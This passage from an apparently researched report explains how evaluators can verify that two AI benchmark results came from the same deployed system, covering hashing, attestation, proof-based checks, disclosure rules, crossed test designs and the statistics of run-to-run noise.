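The symbol ‖ means that the hashes are joined end to end. If the provider published all four parts, a reader could see when only the classifiers had changed between two tests. For short texts such as prompts, the provider should add a long random number before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess the wording and check the guess against the hash.

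A different hash is weak evidence that the model behaves differently. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the hash, but so does saving the same numbers in another file format.

The host Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash. A tester who used a deployment in March could publish its hash, and a second tester could request the same version in June. Abraham and Bucknall write that this lets an evaluator verify that the two versions are bit-identical. That is slightly too strong, because the second tester sees only the hash that Replicate reports and can't inspect the files on its servers. Still, a host with this system can't change a deployment without either issuing a new hash or breaking its own rule, whereas an ordinary host can change one without announcing it.

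Matching hashes can also show that two testers had the same settings when Replicate doesn't state those settings directly. For example, if the numerical precision is part of the hashed content, testers with the same hash had the same precision, even if neither knows what it was.

### One attested request, step by step

For attestation, the host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the general design, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper by Will Cai and colleagues, describes an endpoint that uses it.

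1. The host publishes the expected hashes of the firmware, the operating system, the serving program and the weights. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, testers can compute the software hashes themselves.
2. When the server starts, it hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a running record: R(new) = hash(R(old) ‖ hash(component)). A later component can't erase an earlier entry, because nobody can run the hash backwards. The serving program adds the weights in the same way as it loads them.
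3. Inside the protected area, the program creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key, which signs answers, and gives out the public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures.
4. The tester sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
5. The processor puts the record, the public key and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The graphics chip (GPU) supplies a similar report about itself.
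6. The tester checks the certificates, the random number and the record. If everything matches, the public key belongs to a server that loaded the expected software and weights.
7. The tester sends the prompt. The program runs the model and signs the prompt and answer together.
8. The tester checks the signature and stores it with the report.

A second tester can repeat this later and compare the two records. Matching records show that both servers loaded the same components, so neither tester needs to see the weights and the method also works for closed models. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that auditors who test a system before release keep its record, so that anyone can later check whether the public system still matches it. Without such a check, they argue, auditors must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later answer as possibly coming from an unaudited system.

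Attestation covers only what the server measured. A classifier on another machine could block a request before it arrived, and the signed record would be the same whether that classifier was strict or lenient. The serving program might also read its system prompt from a file that nobody measured. A host could send known testers to the attested server and everyone else to a cheaper one. Two testers who both checked their attestation reports could still compare their results, but they couldn't draw conclusions about ordinary customers.

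Ristea and Mavroudis assume that the provider sets up the protected environment correctly, and say the design offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* adds that testers need open-source serving software and a way to get trustworthy hashes to compare with the report. A routine security patch also changes the record, so two systems that give the same answers will sometimes have different records. When that happens, testers can compare samples of the answers instead.

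### Measured overheads

Attestation is quick. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI models on protected processors and GPUs, needed about 1.18 seconds to produce a full set of evidence. Its own layer, which attests the application, added 0.015 seconds, or 1.27%, to the time for the processor and GPU. The 0.015-second figure is imprecise because the standard deviation across 100 runs was ten times the mean. The verification software didn't recognize all the measurements from the Nvidia H200 GPU, and the test checked only the ones it recognized. Anyone who relies on such a report should ask which measurements the verifier skipped.

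If a tester runs the attestation once and then sends 1,000 signed requests, the 1.18 seconds it takes is negligible. Repeating it for every request would add about 20 minutes. Neither figure includes any slowdown from running the model inside the protected hardware.

That slowdown can be very large on hardware without a protected GPU. *AttestLLM* (2025) studies models that run on a user's own device. Running the whole model in the device's protected area increased response time by 473% for 4-bit weights and 626% for 8-bit weights, so answers took about six to seven times as long. These numbers shouldn't be applied to data centers with protected GPUs.

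*AttestLLM* avoids most of this overhead by running the model outside the protected area and checking watermarks in some of its layers from inside. Its average overhead was 62 times lower, which implies roughly 9%. This weaker check can miss some tampering. In the paper's example, an attacker alters 4 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, and one round of checks misses the change 61% of the time. This matches the probability if each round checks four layers at random, (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (36 × 35 × 34 × 33) = 0.61. A 1,000-token session with a check every 100 tokens has ten rounds, and the chance that all of them miss the change is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%.

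### Checking the calculation itself

Another approach is to run the computation on an ordinary GPU and have a small trusted processor check the results. This is possible because checking a matrix multiplication takes far less work than doing one. Suppose the GPU returns C as the product A × B. The trusted processor picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23) and A(Br) is (63, 143). Cr is also (63, 143), but if the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 1/1,400 as many multiplications as the full calculation. The check can miss an error for some values of r, so the processor draws the numbers in r from a large range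 and keeps them secret until the GPU has returned C.

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) applies verification of GPU results to attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. The method aims to reduce traffic between the GPU and the protected processor, because the model has to wait for it. It works with standard GPUs and treats the GPU and all its software as untrusted, but it doesn't try to keep the model or the prompts secret.

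A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a hash of its model's weights. For a given prompt and answer, it then proves that it knows weights that match the hash and that the model with those weights gives that answer to that prompt. The tester can verify this without seeing the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis note that such a proof can also show that the settings stayed within declared limits.

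The proof covers only the calculation written into it. The system prompt has to be part of x, and a classifier needs its own proof. If the model picks its words at random, the proof also has to fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise, the provider could run the genuine model many times and return whichever answer it preferred.

The main obstacle is overhead, which Cai and colleagues call substantial for large models. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for proof-based audits, identifies two requirements that make verification harder: honest providers should bear little extra overhead, and their weights and internal calculations should stay confidential. It also points out that a provider could bill for more tokens than the model produced without leaving any trace in the answer. This matters to testers who use token counts as a clue that a model has changed, because the provider reports those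 counts.

Demanding proofs for only some answers saves money. The provider signs every answer first and then learns which ones it must prove. If it used another model for 10% of the answers, 30 randomly chosen proofs would expose it 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). At a substitution rate of 1%, about 300 proofs give a 95% chance of detection.

### What outsiders can trace today

None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard lets an outsider trace an API response back to the version in the published safety evaluation, although seven publish safety figures and six compare safety across versions. All nine apply their content policies to the whole service, so a reader also can't tell which policy governed a particular snapshot.

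The score of zero depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. Under the scoring notes, a developer passes if outsiders can use public information to connect the API model to a specific evaluation. Anthropic comes close because it publishes fixed identifiers and says that it tested the released snapshot. But Abraham and Bucknall also expect a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match, and Anthropic offers none. They add that a low score reflects missing public evidence and doesn't imply misconduct.

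### Why a developer may refuse

Developers have several reasons not to keep a model's full configuration fixed or publish it. Ristea and Mavroudis list maintenance, safety improvements, capacity management and gradual rollouts as routine causes of change. A provider may also need different configurations for different countries or account types. If users find a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model, the provider should replace the old classifier even if that makes a benchmark harder to reproduce.

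Secrecy is easier to justify for some components than for others. Publishing a classifier would help attackers find requests that get past it, and rivals could learn from published prompts or serving methods. Verification also costs money. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, protected inference at commercial scale would need key-management systems that don't yet exist for AI.

These are good reasons to keep a classifier's contents secret and to change it quickly, but they don't explain why a provider would hide the date of a change. A log entry such as "cyber classifier changed, 1 July" would give an attacker very little information, but it would give a reader comparing refusal rates from June and July a possible reason for any difference. Abraham and Bucknall expect resistance even to this kind of disclosure, because it increases compliance costs and exposure to audits and reduces the flexibility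 that silent updates allow.

### Terms of service

A tester may also need a developer's permission to check its claims. Six of the nine developers, all but Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, have terms that can restrict benchmarking. Cohere prohibits it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

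Publishing a lot doesn't guarantee outside checks. Cohere earned 62.9% of its applicable points on the scorecard, slightly more than OpenAI's 62.2%, but had the clearest ban.

Companies do enforce such clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API under a competing-product clause. Abraham and Bucknall, citing press reports, say benchmarking was among the concerns. OpenAI builds rival models, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic would cut off a university group. The count of six covers only what the terms could be used for, not how often anyone has used them. The uncertainty may still deter a small group that can't afford a lawyer or depends on its account.

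### Proposed triggers and a safe harbor

Laws and codes often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without saying how large the change must be. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing this wording with three triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
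| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a set limit under the same model name | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would have helped testers of Claude Code most in spring 2026, because they would have learned within days when the new limits on answer length began. Anthropic didn't know about the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, so only the drift trigger could have caught it, and only with prompts that included an hour's idle time. The component list omits numerical precision, hardware and serving software, so a host that moved a model from 16 to 4 bits would have to report the switch only if it changed the model's behavior enough to set off another trigger.

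Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and don't settle which behaviors should count. They warn that providers could tune a model to stay stable on the reference prompts while its behavior changes on others. Changing the reference prompts regularly, or giving qualified outsiders secret prompts, would reduce this risk but not remove it. The proposal suits hosted models best, because anyone can modify open weights after downloading them.

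The triggers wouldn't help if providers could still forbid outside measurement, so Abraham and Bucknall also propose a legal safe harbor for people who benchmark in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The non-commercial condition could exclude companies such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which do a large share of public testing. If testers had to give notice before the test, the provider could prepare for it.

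### Changes after release under EU and California rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. In the code's transparency chapter, the European Commission asks signatories to keep their model documentation up to date. The stricter duties are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced models.

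Under that chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes its versions and how their safeguards differ. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing per answer and serious incidents. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before offering the changed model. Each updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog, and must reach the AI Office within five business days. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

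Much of what matters to a tester falls outside these duties. A stricter classifier would normally make the risks smaller, so it probably wouldn't require an update by itself, even if it raised the refusal rate substantially. The public also sees much less than the AI Office, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive details.

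The chapter gives some testers a protection similar to the proposed safe harbor. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an established one. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. They normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A group that the developer hasn't accepted as an evaluator isn't guaranteed this access or protection.

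California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. But each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides that a model is substantially modified. The report must include a release date, but it need not include a snapshot identifier, hash or classifier version.

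The law also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety *framework* to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the act requires developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification of an AI system, which merges this rule with the one on transparency reports. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act doesn't define "material modification" either.

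Large developers that break these rules, or their own frameworks, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A false claim that a dangerous-capability score came from the released snapshot might fall under this ban, which would give such written confirmations somewhat more weight.

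### What to ask for before testing

Testers have the most influence before they start, while the developer still wants the evaluation. They should ask for:

- The exact identifier and endpoint, and a written statement on whether the public will get the same weights.
- The system prompt and safeguards that will apply to their account, and how these differ from those on an ordinary one.
- An attestation report if the host offers one, or otherwise separate hashes of the weights, prompt and classifiers.
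- A dated log of changes during the test, including urgent fixes, even if each entry names only the component.
- A date until which the tested version will stay available, so that others can repeat the test.
- Written permission to benchmark and publish, with any review before publication limited to confidential material.
- A contact who can look up individual requests in the serving logs, and the date on which those logs will be deleted.

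## Working out how much disagreement remains

The two published scores alone aren't enough to work out how much of the gap between them comes from the systems, the testers' methods or chance, because each tester used one method on one system, so the method and the system changed together.

### Letting each tester run both systems

Testers can use a crossed design to separate differences between the systems from differences between their methods. Each tester runs both systems on the same tasks. In an invented example, tester A published a refusal rate of 90% for system 1, and tester B published 70% for system 2. Each then tests the other's system with their own harness, settings and grader.

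| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester A's method | 90% (published) | 84% |
| Tester B's method | 80% | 70% (published) |

The systems differ by 6 points under A's method and by 10 under B's, an average of 8. The methods differ by 10 points on system 1 and by 14 on system 2, an average of 12. If A1 stands for A's score on system 1, and so on, the two parts are:

system part = ½[(A1 − A2) + (B1 − B2)]

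method part = ½[(A1 − B1) + (A2 − B2)]

The two parts always add up to the published gap, A1 − B2, which is 20 points here. Both parts still include any chance variation in the four scores. The design also gives the interaction, (A1 − A2) − (B1 − B2), which is −4 points here. If it is close to zero, the systems differ by about the same amount whoever tests them. If it is large, the size of the system part depends on which tester's method one uses.

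Often one of the four cells is missing, for example because only A had access to a pre-release version. Without B's score on system 1, the testers would attribute 6 points to the system and 14 to the method. Without A's score on system 2, they would attribute 10 points to each. In either case they can't calculate the interaction, so they have to assume it is zero. If both unpublished cells are missing, as they are for most pairs of reports, the two remaining scores are consistent with any split between system and method.

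*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, to compare pairs of models that had both run in the same two harnesses. One harness solved 95 more issues than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4, an interaction of 8.8 percentage points. In another comparison, the harness that did better with one model did worse with the other, and filling in a missing cell by assuming no interaction would have given an error of 15.1 points. Six of the nine interactions were still significant after a correction for multiple tests. The harnesses may not have caused all of these differences, because the submissions came from different teams and dates, and repeat submissions of one harness with one model differed by a median of 5.4 points.

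Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula that adds one number for the harness to one for the language model, and it explained 98.9% of the variation in 20 scores. This is weak evidence that interactions are small. With ten harnesses and seven language models, the formula has 16 free numbers to fit those 20 scores, so it would fit well almost regardless of how large the interactions were.

Running more tasks doesn't replace a missing cell. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, split the variation in scores on 22 agent benchmarks into parts due to models, harnesses, tasks and their interactions. They calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models as

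reliability = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(IM)/n + σ²(MA)/h + σ²(e)/(nh)]

Here σ²(M) is the variance between models, σ²(IM) and σ²(MA) are the variances of the model's interactions with tasks and with harnesses, σ²(e) is the remaining variance, n is the number of tasks and h is the number of harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except σ²(MA)/h. If σ²(M) is 1 and σ²(MA) is 0.5, the reliability of a test with one harness can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks it has. A second harness raises the limit to 0.8. In the benchmarks studied, infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability by at most about 0.1.

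A tester's method also has several parts, and changing only one of them can mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) swapped the grader and the harness of one benchmark, separately and together. With the original, heavily automated harness, all seven models submitted identical output, so each grader gave them all the same score. Replacing only the grader would have suggested that the grader didn't matter.

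Software faults can also be mistaken for differences in method. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared models and harnesses in a controlled experiment and traced the largest gaps for Claude Opus almost entirely to a bug in the provider's software. It reports results with and without the affected attempts, and other testers should do the same.

Testers should all run the same setup before they exchange systems. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia did this with two open models. They first agreed on a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and each institute then varied particular settings. A large gap between the institutes' results in the first round would have suggested a difference that nobody had listed.

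### How much chance contributes

If each of the four cells contains a single run, they can't show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a single-run design can't compute its own noise floor, and it reports running everything three times. Two systems must differ by roughly 1.96 × √(2σ²) for a test to distinguish them, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one score.

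For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything between runs. The best and worst runs of a single setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't help. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of their results, the formula gives 4.2 points, so two testers with the same system and method would see a larger gap in about one comparison out of twenty.

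Testers who use the same tasks will disagree less by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance into data variance, which comes from the choice of tasks, and prediction variance, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same task. Suppose a model solves half of the possible tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The total variance per task is 0.24, of which 0.15 is prediction variance. If two testers each draw their own 200 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If they use the same 200 tasks, only the prediction variance remains and the standard deviation falls to 3.9 points.

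Testers who skip the repeat runs can easily mistake chance for a difference between systems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared which problems would be labelled difficult for models trained from different random starting points. Two tests of one unchanged model disagreed about 81% as much as tests of the different models did. A few repeats may not be enough to rank systems with close results, either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the weaker of two coding agents came out ahead in 28 to 44% of comparisons with three runs each.

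Halving the gap between two scores quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods that automatically improve an agent's harness, estimates that detecting a 6.6-point gap on Terminal-Bench with 80% power would take 6 independent runs per method, while a 1.2-point gap would take 181. Those runs also vary because each one produces a different harness, so simply repeating a benchmark should take fewer runs.

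### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network range, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Because UK AISI ran both tests, differences between testers' methods do not affect the comparison. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that the first checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

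Fisher's exact test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the checkpoint made no difference, the nine successes were equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts, giving 167,960 possible arrangements. In 31,060 of them, or 18.5%, the newer checkpoint has six or more successes. The older checkpoint is equally likely to have six or more, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. Given three successes for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed nine out of ten to reach the 5% level.

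The number of attempts needed to detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² ≈ 39

Detecting a real difference of this size with 80% power would take about 40 attempts per checkpoint, and somewhat more with Fisher's test, which is stricter than this approximation. With ten attempts each, such a difference would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +60 points, so the newer checkpoint could be anything from slightly worse on this range to at least twice as good.

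Other evidence suggests that the model did improve between checkpoints. The first checkpoint never finished a second range, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first also had ten attempts, which the cited pages don't state outright, the second range alone gives a p-value of 0.21, and an exact test that combines the two ranges gives about 0.07. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and finds the newer checkpoint much stronger than the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5. Part of that finding is based on UK AISI's ranges, so the two sources overlap. The newer checkpoint is still probably better, and the wider set of benchmarks is stronger evidence for this than the gap between 3 and 6.

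UK AISI could also have learned more from the same number of attempts. Besides recording whether attempts finished, the institute counted how many of the range's 32 steps each attempt completed, and the first checkpoint averaged 22. If the reports gave the step count of every attempt for both checkpoints, a reader could compare two sets of ten numbers, which usually reveals a difference more easily than comparing two counts of successes.

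### Bounding a 12-point gap

Most readers can't arrange a crossed design, but they can often estimate how much each known difference could have contributed to a gap in scores. In an invented example, testers A and B ran the same 400 tasks under one model name and reported scores of 70% and 58%. Repeat runs suggest chance could produce a gap of up to about 4 points.

| Known difference | Evidence | How much it could lower B's score |
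|---|---|---|
| Host | That month, B's host kept 96–100% of the reference accuracy on similar tasks | 0 to 2.8 points |
| Reasoning effort | B repeats the test at A's higher level and gains a little | 1 to 4 points |
| Refusals | B's account refused 12 tasks, which B counted as failures; A's refused none | 0 to 3 points |

Together these differences explain between 1 and 9.8 points of the 12-point gap, leaving 2.2 to 11. Saved answers can narrow the range. If A's system solved eight of the twelve tasks that B's account refused, refusals probably lowered B's score by about 2 points. The differences then explain 3 to 8.8 points, leaving 3.2 to 9. Chance could account for 3.2 points but not 9, so known differences and chance explain the whole gap only if the host and the effort level both had close to their largest possible effect.

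Adding the ranges assumes that the differences act separately. A host that cuts off long answers also shortens the reasoning, so the host and effort rows may include some of the same loss. An effect measured in one harness may also be very different in another, as happened with effort for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. B should therefore measure the effect of effort in the harness used for B's main test.

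B's most useful next step would be to repeat the test on A's host at A's effort level, which removes two of the three ranges. Suppose B's score rises to 61%. Refusals would explain about 2 of the remaining 9 points, and the other 7 would be more than chance normally produces. This wouldn't show that the systems differed, because the harness or the grader could explain the gap. The testers would need to exchange saved answers for regrading, or fill in the missing cells, before blaming the provider.

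### Four verdicts on sameness

After filling in the comparison record for both reports and doing any checks that are still possible, a reader can reach one of four verdicts on whether the testers examined the same system. This verdict is separate from whether their scores agree.

| Verdict | Evidence needed | What a reader may write |
|---|---|---|
| Same system confirmed | Matching attestation records that cover weights, prompt and classifiers, or both testers ran published weights with the same hash, software and settings | "Both tests used the same system, so the gap comes from method or chance." |
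| Probably the same | Same snapshot, host, settings and safeguards, with no logged change between the dates, plus a comparison of samples with known power that found no difference | "We found no sign of a change, and our check would have caught a swapped model about 90% of the time." |
| Unknown | A blank field that could have moved the score noticeably, and no useful comparison of samples | "Two tests under this name gave 70% and 58%. We can't tell whether they examined the same system." |
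| Different | The records show different snapshots, safeguards, hosts or settings, or a comparison of samples finds a difference again after the testers have matched every setting they can | "The scores describe two different systems, and both may be correct." |

A reader can write without qualification that B failed to replicate A's result on the same system only under the first verdict. Under the second, the reader can write that B probably failed to replicate it. Each verdict should also include its limits, a rule that Reynolds applies to each step of an argument from benchmark results. For example, we may know that two testers had the same system for English questions through the API in June, but not whether they did for other languages or dates.

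A verdict of "probably the same" needs more support than a test that found no significant difference. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between any two neighboring entries among the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, but warn that this doesn't make those entries equivalent. A reader who wants to call two scores equal should first choose a margin, such as 3 points, and then check that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. An interval from −1 to +9 includes zero, but it extends past that margin and so doesn't support a claim of equality.

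The Mythos Preview checkpoints are an example of the fourth verdict. According to Epoch AI, some commentators used results from the early checkpoint to argue that the model was no better than GPT-5.5. They may have been right about that checkpoint, but Anthropic's partners had received the stronger one.

The third verdict is not a judgment of the testers' honesty. A missing date or effort level is weak evidence that a tester was hiding something, because most testers leave such details out. If about 82% of honest testers omit the date, as in the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor examined, and all dishonest testers do, an omission multiplies the odds of dishonesty by about 1.2. That would raise a reader's suspicion from 5% to about 6%. Some testers also can't disclose details because they signed a confidentiality agreement.

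If a report doesn't give the effort level, a reader may say so, but may say the testers declined to provide it only if someone asked and they refused. An unknown detail doesn't justify claiming that the tester chose a favorable version, that the result contradicts the developer, or that the provider secretly swapped the model. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a provider's routine changes need not reflect deception or negligence.

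### Explaining away an inconvenient finding

A long list of possible differences could let anyone dismiss any result. A developer that dislikes an outside group's finding can point to a different host, an older checkpoint or a missing setting, and at least one of these differences will usually be real. This is a serious risk, because a reader who looks hard for differences only when a result is unwelcome will nearly always find some.

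To guard against this, a difference should count as an explanation only if the person proposing it states which way it moves the score, by how much, and on what evidence. In the invented example, "B used another host" explains none of the gap, while "B's host lost up to 4% of its accuracy on similar tasks that month" explains at most 2.8 points. If nobody knows the direction of an effect, the difference widens the range of possible gaps on both sides and can't be used to shrink the gap. For the Mythos Preview checkpoints, for example, the interval from −12 to +60 points is too wide to correct anyone's score.

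The list also has to include differences that narrowed the gap. If B had allowed the model a second try on each failed task, and this had raised B's score by 1 to 3 points, the unexplained part of the gap would be 1 to 3 points larger. Readers should write the list before they know which report it favors, or have someone else write it. They should apply the same checks to results they like. If two reports agree although one tester used a weaker host and a lower effort level, that agreement needs an explanation.

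The best evidence for an explanation of a gap between two scores is that the gap shrinks as predicted when testers remove the suspected cause. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a test of Llama 3.1 405B by institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute scored 89.9% and the American one 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how they extracted the final answers and how much text they let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%, so these two factors had caused almost all of the 6.5-point gap.

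On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 at the American institute and 73.3 at the British one. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its prompts. The institutes attributed the gap to these differences, which are a likely cause. But they don't report running the same prompts at all three institutes, so nobody has shown that the differences account for all 9.4 points.

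Even when testers can fully explain a gap between two scores, the lower score can still be correct. For example, a model may give more harmful answers on a cheap host because that host runs it without a classifier. That explains the gap, but people who use the host still get the harmful answers.
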